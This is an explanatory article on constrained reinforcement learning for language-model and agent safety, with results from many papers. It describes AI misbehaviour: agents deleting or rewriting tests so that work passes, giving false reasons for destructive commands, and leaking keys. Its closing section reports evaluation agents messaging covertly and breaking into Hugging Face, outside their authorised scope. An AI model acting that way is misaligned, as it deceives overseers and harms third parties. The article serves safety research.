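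The researchers started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on a public set of 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each of three rounds, they collected prompts, sampled answers, had crowdworkers label the answers, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that had worked.

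They built their own evaluation set from prompts written for the 14 categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each attack session. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, its answers would win about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

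The researchers also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations.

The drop from 53% to 2% is strong evidence because people judged the answers. It is weaker evidence about new situations because the researchers' own annotation team did the labelling, some test prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, and every conversation had a single turn.

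### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for a weakness of constraining the average cost. If a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which is within a budget of 0, but the second answer is unsafe.

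This is worse than the averaging in the two-route example. There, a trip without a collision costs 0, so safe trips can lower the average cost but can't cancel the cost of a collision, and a budget of 0.05 never allows collisions on more than 5% of trips. Negative costs remove that limit. A model could answer two prompts in three with responses that cost 5, which an annotator would label unsafe 99% of the time, and refuse the third at a cost of −10, for an average cost of exactly 0.

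The scale of the cost is therefore partly at fault. If the designer averaged P(unsafe) instead of C, this model's average would be about 0.66, above any sensible budget. The model could still give harmful answers to a few prompts, but each refusal could offset harm only up to its own share of the budget.

Peng and colleagues also produced the problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was within the budget, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer.

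### A penalty for each harmful answer

Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. The two answers above then cost 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5, and the penalty remains until the second answer is safe. Each update scores safe answers only on helpfulness and also applies the penalty λC to unsafe ones. The weight λ grows with the average positive cost and can never fall, as with any zero-cost constraint, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

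RePO's formal constraint requires every response the model could give to have a cost of 0 or less. No ordinary language model can satisfy this, because it gives every response a nonzero probability, including harmful ones. Because λ has an upper limit, RePO in practice applies a large penalty to harmful responses. This stops safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, but training can still favor a harmful response if its reward is high enough.

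The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. All three started from the same two models. Under the cost model, "safe" means a cost of at most 0, while GPT-4 judged safety directly.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
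| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

With Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had an average cost far below 0, but the cost model classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO gave the largest number of safe answers under both judges. Its reward-model score rose slightly for both starting models, while Safe RLHF's fell.

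The researchers trained against the same cost model that produced the table's scores, so those scores probably overstate safety. GPT-4 judged far fewer answers safe, and with Alpaca-7B it ranked SACPO above Safe RLHF, reversing the cost model's order. The cost model scored answers to the test portion of the training dataset, while GPT-4 mostly judged answers to prompts from other collections, so the gap could come from the judge, the prompts or both. RePO's gain held on the other collections, where the share of answers GPT-4 judged safe rose from 24% to 72%, but more than a quarter were still unsafe.

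### Training without a cost model

Safe RLHF trains three networks, one each for the reward, the cost and the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) showed how to leave out the reward model in ordinary RLHF. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model. The difference in reward between two answers can therefore be read off from how much more likely training made one than the other. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly until its probabilities fit the human rankings.

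With a constraint, the best policy depends on r − λc, but people have ranked answers only by r and by c, never by the combination. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve this in two steps. They first train a model π_r on the helpfulness rankings with ordinary DPO. They then train the final model π on the harmlessness rankings, using the cost difference that the two models imply:

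c(A) − c(B) = (β/λ) · [ln(π_r(A)/π_r(B)) − ln(π(A)/π(B))]

Suppose A gives instructions for picking a lock, B is a refusal, and β and λ are both 1. If π_r is three times as likely to produce A as B, and π is three times as likely to produce B as A, the implied cost difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Annotators should call A the more harmful answer 90% of the time. If they do so 99% of the time, the second step makes A even less likely.

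The table compares this method, PD-DPO, with others that Du and colleagues discuss.

| Method | Networks to train | How λ is set |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3 | adjusted throughout training |
| PeCAN | 3 | calculated once, from the starting model's answers |
| SACPO | 2 | chosen by the designer |
| PD-DPO | 2 | chosen by the designer, or adjusted in a short final stage |
| SafeDPO | 1 | no multiplier |

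SafeDPO changes the data instead. Whenever annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it reverses the preference and then runs ordinary DPO. Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO did much worse than their own method.

The convergence proof for PD-DPO covers a version that repeatedly collects human judgments of whether sampled answers are safe, updates λ, and retrains the model. This version outputs a random choice among all the models from training, which is even less practical here than for robots because each one is a complete language model. In the experiments, the researchers either fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4 or continued training the λ = 2 model for 20 steps while adjusting λ. The second method still depends on a cost model, but it uses the one released with Safe RLHF instead of training a new one.

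On test prompts from the training dataset, the versions with a fixed λ of 2 or more beat most competing models but not the final Safe RLHF model, which needed much more memory. PD-DPO did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA is outside the training distribution, but it tests truthfulness and gives little information about how models respond to requests for dangerous help. Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models were again the judges, so the scores don't reflect any harm those models fail to detect.

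GPT-4 ranked the methods in a similar order, but it tended to rate the same models as both safer and more helpful. Du and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 rates safer models as more helpful on sensitive questions. If so, GPT-4's ratings are weak evidence that a method preserved helpfulness. This doubt applies less to Safe RLHF's gains, because human evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about them.

Du and colleagues report that the short stage with an adjustable λ greatly improves the model, but their detailed scores are hard to reconcile with this. At the recommended budget of 1.495, the adjustable version scores −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness, where higher is better on both scales. The version with λ fixed at 3 scores 10.6 and 0.1 on the same test with the same judges.

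The results also depend heavily on the cost model. Harmlessness is the negative of the average cost, so at budgets of 1.495, 1.5 and 1.6 the average costs were 3.0, 4.5 and 5.6, all well over budget. These costs were measured with a different Safe RLHF cost model from the one used to adjust λ, so a model can meet its budget on one cost model and exceed it on another. Raising the budget from 1.4 to 1.6 also raised the average cost from −2.5 to 5.6, so the budget is very hard to set.

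### Limiting the reward model's score

A constraint can also guard against errors in the reward model. If training pushes a reward model's score too high, answers get worse, for example by becoming wordy or inventing facts to sound expert. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect using a fixed gold-standard reward model in place of human raters. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use constraints to keep a score from rising past its proxy point, the value beyond which further increases make answers worse.

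In one study, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, the researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell. When they trained on both together, the average peaked at a different pair of reward scores than the two peaks found separately, so a designer can't find the limit for each reward by testing it alone.

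The researchers then reversed the usual roles of goal and constraint. In one version, the agent's main goal is to stay close to the original model, and the constraints require each reward score to reach its proxy point. This sets a minimum, but it also works as a limit. Once a score reaches its proxy point, its multiplier falls towards zero and the constraint stops pushing the score higher. The score can still drift upwards if training on the other reward raises it too. A stricter version requires the score to equal its proxy point, so the multiplier can turn negative and push the score back down.

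Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved the evaluation score. But finding the proxy points takes either several full training runs with regular quality checks or a search during a single run. Both approaches need a trustworthy measure of quality, which the reward model was supposed to replace. The test also involved no human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a language model as the reward model. It found that the function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 made them respond too slowly, and replaced it with simple clipping.

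A cost budget gives the cost model similar protection. Once the average cost is within budget, λ falls and training puts less weight on lowering the cost further. Without a budget, that pressure might reward the language model for refusing everything.

### Results from 2026

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the constraint at inference time and leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc, with λ calibrated beforehand. In tests with Llama and Qwen models on prompts from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset of safety labels, smaller multipliers broke the limit on average cost and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated λ met the limit almost exactly, including for Llama-3.1-8B. This supports the calibration, but the limit is again an average, and picking the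 best of many samples can favour harmful answers whose cost the cost model underestimates.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the problem, maximising safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. Its experiment used *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the policy chose between two candidate answers per prompt. On the 74,000 training examples, the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 and the helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65, almost exactly the required minimum. On 7,000 test examples, the new policy scored −1.60 and −0.63. Learned models produced these scores, the test prompts came from the same dataset, and choosing between two answers is much easier than writing one.

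*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the constraint as a game in which an opponent picks the worst multiplier from a fixed set. Its language-model experiment tests whether the algorithm converges, so it gives little evidence about safety.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, deals most directly with compensation. It sets one budget for helping with harmful requests and another for refusing benign ones. A harmless answer to a cooking question therefore cannot make up for instructions for a weapon, and a model that refuses everything exceeds the second budget. The costs are probabilities, so no answer can have a negative cost. The limit on harmful requests is still an average, so a budget of 0.05 would allow full compliance with one harmful request in 20.

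The method also takes the split between harmful and benign prompts from the training data rather than from the scoring model, because such models flag too many benign requests and would teach the policy to refuse them. This works for a prepared dataset, but someone has to sort the prompts correctly first. If a harmful request ends up in the benign group, the policy earns a reward for answering it and a penalty for refusing.

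## Applying cost constraints to general-purpose agents

A chatbot's episode ends after one response. A general-purpose agent works towards a goal over many steps, by running commands, browsing the web, calling other programs or moving a robot's arm, and its user can ask for almost anything. A CMDP describes sequences of actions, so in principle it suits such an agent better than it suits a chatbot. But it also makes assumptions about the state, the cost, the episodes and the list of harms, which hold for the delivery robot but often not for a general-purpose agent.

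### Where the assumptions fail

A CMDP policy chooses its action from the current state, which the agent is assumed to know, as the delivery robot always knows that it is at the depot. Most agents see only part of their surroundings. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. A software agent sees only the text it has read so far, which may not show that the folder it is about to clear holds another team's only backup. Theorists handle this with the partially observable MDP, in which the policy acts on its history of observations. But an agent that cannot tell the backup folder from a folder of rubbish must still treat them the same way.

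A robot's sensor records a collision in the step in which it happens, so the cost signal comes at the same time as the harm. But if an agent leaks a password, there is no visible effect until someone uses it, perhaps months after the episode ended.

An expected cost is an average over many episodes that start in the same way, but real-world episodes can't always be repeated. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its plan. A customer database without a backup can't be reset the way a simulated room can. Measuring rare harms also takes many episodes. An evaluator needs about 30,000 tasks without a leak to be 95% confident that an agent leaks a password in fewer than one task in 10,000.

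The designer of a CMDP writes one cost function for each harm before training starts. A general-purpose agent that fixes software one day and books flights the next encounters harms that the designer did not anticipate and wrote no cost function for.

### Costs for fixing a software fault

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a fault in the login code of a private project and forbids five things. For each prohibition, the table lists a simple cost and a harm that the cost would miss.

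| Prohibition | The cost is 1 when | Harm with a cost of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing access keys | a message leaving the machine contains a key | the agent writes the key to a log that others can read |
| Sending private code to outside services | a web request contains a line of the project's code | the agent describes the code in its own words |
| Changing the live system's settings | the agent edits a settings file | the agent runs a program that changes them |
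| Deleting tests | a test file disappears | the agent rewrites a test so that it always passes |
| Destructive commands without evidence | the agent deletes files and gives no reason | the agent gives a false reason |

The second cost is also too broad. Programmers often paste an error message into a search engine, and the message may quote a line of code. A budget of zero would prevent the agent from doing this and make network access much less useful, while a budget of 0.05 could let it send private code out on one task in 20.

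A positive budget for deleted tests produces the same kind of policy as the two-route example. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever all remaining tests pass. An honest repair succeeds on 70% of tasks, while deleting the failing test always works. Under a budget of 0.05 deletions per task, the best feasible policy deletes the test on 5% of tasks, which raises its average reward from 0.7 to 0.715. A designer who means to forbid deleting tests does not want this policy. With a budget of zero, the agent always attempts the honest repair, unless it finds a harm listed in the last column.

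Some of these rules call for a shield rather than a budget. A program can check before each edit whether the agent is about to change a settings file or a test, and refuse. Li and colleagues allow the repair agent to edit only the login folder. A shield needs no multiplier and no estimate of a rate. A cost is still useful alongside it, because an agent that keeps running into refusals gets little done, and a cost for each refused attempt would teach it to look for a permitted way to do the task. But whether a description reveals private code is a matter of judgement, so the cost for that has to come from a cost model, and cost models make errors.

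### Constrained training for robots that follow instructions

The most direct use of CMDPs for general-purpose agents so far is in robotics. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "find a bed", and outputs a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one in simulated homes, drawing on 150,000 generated indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. The researchers wrote rules for five hazards:

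- getting stuck or bumping repeatedly in tight corners;
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but no longer sees;
- damaging fragile things near the target;
- knocking down something in a precarious position, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Each violation has a cost of 1. Three of the rules concern a sequence of events, so the cost of breaking them is incurred only at the last step of the sequence. The researchers leave open how to assign that cost to the steps that caused the harm.

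The researchers trained the model with a Lagrangian method and set the cost limit at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model for the task alone. In the finding task, FLaRe's cost settled at 11.6 per episode, so the limit was about 2.3. They say that this avoids arbitrary absolute values, but it also makes the limit depend on how dangerous the unconstrained robot happened to be. If FLaRe's robot had broken the rules twice as often, the constrained robot would have been allowed twice as many violations.

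| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% (12.4) | 75.0% (4.8) | 86.5% (1.9) |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% (7.1) | 91.8% (7.5) | 92.8% (0.4) |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% (43.4) | 45.0% (18.2) | 63.7% (8.1) |

*Each cell gives the success rate, with the average cost per episode in brackets.*

The paper's headline cost reduction of 83.58% is the drop in total cost over the three tasks, and about two thirds of that drop comes from the last task. A second table in the paper gives the last task's cost as 8.984 instead of 8.084, which would make the reduction 82%. The reduction is large either way, and the robot was no less successful.

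Zhang and colleagues also trained with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the planted hazards. The cost in the finding task was then 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty. An agent learns little from a cost function about events that never occur in training. When they changed the colours of objects and rooms at test time, the cost of the combined task rose from 9.0 to 15.3. The multiplier had balanced cost and reward for the training scenes, and nothing adjusts that balance when the robot works elsewhere.

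They also gave the robots impossible instructions. The FLaRe robot's average cost in these episodes was 71.7, compared with 2.2 for the constrained robot. This is encouraging for agents with open-ended tasks, which will often receive requests they cannot fulfil. The team then ran the pick-up policy on a physical two-armed robot and reports that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but supports this only with a description and videos.

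In SafeVLA's formal model, the reward depends on the instruction, but the costs are the same for every instruction. For example, the robot should keep off a lit stove whatever it has to fetch. This suits hazards that stay the same from task to task, for which the conjecture about transferable prohibitions is most plausible. In the coding task, the prohibitions come with the instruction, and one user may ask the agent to change a settings file that the previous user wanted protected.

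### Violations that the average allows

A success rate that ignores costs doesn't show how often a robot reaches its goal by breaking a rule. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retrained SafeVLA in five simulated environments and counted only episodes that reached the goal without any violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA, safe successes | SafeVLA, average cost | ShieldVLA, safe successes | ShieldVLA, average cost |
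|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22% | 2.7 | 32% | 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| SafeVLA's navigation task | 59% | 1.8 | 68% | 1.4 |
| SafeVLA's combined task | 34% | 9.0 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.5 |

If the retrained model behaved like the original, SafeVLA's robot reached the goal in 86.5% of navigation episodes but broke a rule on the way in about a third of those. Its average cost was still within the budget, which is all that an expected-cost constraint requires.

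Tayal and Nambi replace the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a test at each state. They give every state a safety margin ℓ, positive when the state is safe and negative when it breaks a rule, and train a network to estimate

V(s) = max over π of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

The network estimates the worst discounted safety margin the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe. A negative value means that no policy can avoid a violation, so the states with negative values form the backward reachable tube. Training uses only the reward where the network classifies the policy's action as safe, and only the safety estimate elsewhere. In a comparison on the wheeled robot, this method had a safe success rate of 54%, compared with 33% when the same network was used as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty.

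The margins come from a vision-language model that looks at each frame and answers five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading for it. A single label per episode, safe or unsafe, calibrates the answers. When the researchers used a plain collision signal instead, the wheeled robot became safer (a cost of 2.8 instead of 6.9), but only 31% of its episodes were safe successes. In the combined task the plain signal gave more safe successes, 60% against 49%, so the paper's case for graded scores holds only in some environments. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but the reductions in its table average 47% across the five environments. All the tests were simulations, and even in the best result a third of episodes were not safe successes.

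*SafeDojo* (2026) addresses repeatability by training a VLA inside a learned video generator, where the robot can collide with imagined objects. One network estimates from the imagined frames whether the task is succeeding, and another predicts the probability of contact at each step. A Lagrangian method caps the predicted cost at 0.2. On a benchmark of tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target, the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. When obstacles were in places that training had not covered, it was only competitive with the best method that uses no world model. On a real robot arm, it had the highest average rate of safe successes over five tasks, and adapting it required only collision-free demonstrations, 50 per task.

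The cost of a trajectory in *SafeDojo* is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. A trajectory with three certain contacts and no other risk therefore has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. The multiplier depends on predicted rather than measured cost, so it does not reveal kinds of contact that the network fails to predict.

Other researchers doubt that training is enough. *VLSA* (2025) adds a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot is working, arguing that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and sets no explicit boundary at that stage. *SafeDojo* objects that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which robots in open settings rarely have. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) presents constrained training as an alternative to deployment-time filters, but a designer can use both, and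 the results above suggest that a trained policy needs some check at run time.

### Budgets for tokens and money

Researchers also train language models under explicit budgets, but in the following examples the budgets limit length or money rather than harm. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a Lagrangian method to cap the average number of tokens a model uses on mathematics problems.

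The first version of the penalty applied to every token, and the model drifted towards extremely short answers. The revised version therefore applied only to the excess over the budget, max(0, L − B)/B, where L is the answer's length and B the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a small reasoning model went from 5,176 tokens per answer to 2,462, while its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. With a budget of 1,500, another model went from 9,940 tokens to 2,914, and its accuracy fell by two points.

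Both models exceeded their budgets on the test problems, one by 23% and the other by 94%. Answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing, and the test sets also included competition problems that need longer answers. Exceeding a token budget is a minor problem, but a 94% overrun of a harm budget would mean nearly twice the permitted harm as soon as the tasks got harder.

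Liu and colleagues also cap the multiplier, at about 1 for a budget of 2,000, so that a correct long answer never scores below a wrong short one. This makes sense for length, but a penalty for harm needs to be able to outweigh task success, because an agent that fixes the fault and leaks the key should score below one that fails and leaks nothing.

In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) apply the budget to every answer instead of the average. An answer over the limit gets no reward, however good it is. An untrained model would almost never get a reward under a tight limit, so training starts with a loose limit and tightens it as the model improves. In one example, the solution to a shopping problem shrinks from three sentences to "100*.7=70". If the limit were on harm, the method would reward violations early in training that it later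 forbids, which is tolerable only in a simulator. The delivery robot would still always take the short route, as it would under any rule that gives an over-budget run zero reward.

In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) minimize spending subject to a reliability constraint. For each question, a controller decides whether to accept a cheap model's answer, accept an expensive model's answer, or have both models try again, for up to four rounds. The set of answers it returns must contain the right one with a chosen probability, provided that some sequence of choices would have found it. The researchers use a version of CPO to train the controller, a network with three small layers, and leave the language models unchanged. They report up to 30% lower spending than other cost-saving methods on two question-answering benchmarks.

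These experiments are good evidence that Lagrangian and trust-region methods work on language models when the cost is exact, but they provide little evidence about harm, because tokens and dollars have none of the difficulties in the table of coding rules. A counter records each token as the model produces it, the model can make up for overspending on one question by spending less on the next, and nobody has to anticipate every way of spending a dollar.

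### Rules that the model writes for itself

If the designer cannot list every harm, the agent may be able to. *LCO* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026) studies agents that revise their work after feedback and become more harmful with each revision, even though they are not being trained. Earlier researchers found, for example, that GPT-4 wrote more toxic tweets when it repeatedly revised them for engagement.

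Their method first prompts the model to act as a safety expert and write three to five specific rules for the task, such as "do not delete protected files". The model then produces several candidate answers or actions, combines the better ones and alters the worse ones. Another model, GPT-4o, picks the best, and if every candidate breaks the rules, the agent stops. The researchers call this constrained optimisation, but it has no budget or multiplier, and the model's weights don't change.

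The table compares the method with no defence and with a prompt that tells the model to put safety before the task.

| Model | Toxicity rose: no defence | Safety-first prompt | LCO | Unsafe tool use: no defence | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
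| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 14.6% | 6.3% |

Random fluctuation alone would raise toxicity in about half the runs, so on this measure LCO mostly removed the upward trend. The abstract's reductions of "39%" and "15.23%" are percentage points for GPT-4, the model that improved most on toxicity. The simple prompt did better than LCO on toxicity with GPT-3.5 and Qwen, and on helpfulness with all four models. The tool-use results favour LCO more clearly, though the paper gives LCO's rate for GPT-3.5 as 7.0% in one table and 2.1% in another.

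Self-written rules address the problem of a fixed list of harms because they are new for each task. In the coding example, a model might well add "do not weaken tests" to the user's five prohibitions. However, a language model also judges whether a run was unsafe, so a harm missed by both the model that writes the rules and the model that judges the result does not appear in the table.

### Rules that weaken as work changes hands

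A trained robot carries its prohibitions in its weights. An agent that receives them as text can lose them along the way. Li and colleagues call this constraint drift and describe five forms of it:

- **Memory.** A summary turns "do not delete anything outside the login folder" into "clean up irrelevant files".
- **Authority.** An agent with permission to read the settings passes the job on, and the next agent edits them.
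- **Information flow.** A key turns up in a message between two agents.
- **Accountability.** A log shows that a file is gone but not who allowed the deletion.
- **Optimisation.** An agent deletes a failing test because that makes the task look finished.

Some researchers argue that constrained reinforcement learning does not help when a rule is lost between agents, because it assumes the constraint is already available as a cost or a label. If the third agent in a chain never received the rule, adding a penalty to its reward does not identify which rule applied.

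When an agent delegates work, the task can also exceed its budget even if every helper stays within its own. Suppose an agent with a budget of 0.05 harmful events per task splits the task between ten helpers and gives each a budget of 0.05. The total for the task can then reach 0.5. The agent has to pass its remaining budget along with the work, and the helpers have to share it and keep track of what is left, as the robot does when Sootla and colleagues include the remaining budget z in its state.

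Li and colleagues propose, roughly, that a central program keep the current rules, permissions and remaining budgets in a signed record and check every critical action against it before the action happens. Training then compares only runs that kept the rules. A run that broke one gets a negative score in proportion to the breach, however good its result. Apart from the record-keeping, this is close to a limit on every episode with a fixed penalty, so the proposal is new mostly in where the cost signal comes from.

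Their experiment replays 4,979 recorded runs of agent teams in healthcare, finance, law and business, and counts how many leaked private information.

| Check | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Either internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check at every step | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

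A cost function based only on the final answer would have recorded leaks in 27% of runs, although 69% had a leak somewhere. Training against that cost could bring the recorded rate close to zero without reducing internal leaks.

The researchers also searched for the best rule for what to remove from each channel. Removing everything stopped all leaks but also removed all the information the agents were allowed to share. The best rule kept all the permitted information and left too much forbidden information exposed in 1.7% of held-out test runs.

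This is solid evidence that leaks occur in places an output filter does not check. It does not yet show anything about delegation, because the replay did not test permissions passed from agent to agent, and the recorded agents could not react to having their messages cut. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Agents outside their authorised scope in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, which measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying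 to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A cost of 1 for any contact with a system outside the exercise would have covered the break-in, whatever the motive. Measuring that cost would have required a recorder at the edge of the network, because an agent's own account of what it touched may be incomplete. But a recorder that can recognise such a contact in time can also block it, so a working barrier would have been more useful here than a budget. The cost would still have been useful in earlier training, to make agents less inclined to test the barrier.

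The messages are harder to cover with a cost function. A designer who believes that the agents cannot communicate has no reason to define a cost for messages, and each message may look harmless by itself. Per-agent budgets would not have helped either, because 1,200 agents that each stay within a limit of 0.05 incidents on average may together cause an average of 60.

A cybersecurity exercise also rewards actions inside its boundary that are forbidden outside it. A cost function that depends only on the type of action cannot distinguish the two cases, so the state must include the authorised scope, and the agent must be able to observe it. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, part of the problem was their goal, which a cap on one kind of cost does not change.

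In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reliability here is a rate, which an expected-cost budget can limit, but even a low rate may be too high. An agent that handles a million tasks a day and leaves its scope on one in 10,000 does so 100 times a day. Measuring the rate also requires a written scope for every task. Testers can write one in advance, but a user who asks an agent to tidy a shared drive usually hasn't decided which files the request covers. Without that decision, nobody can say whether deleting a particular file should have a cost of 0 or 1.
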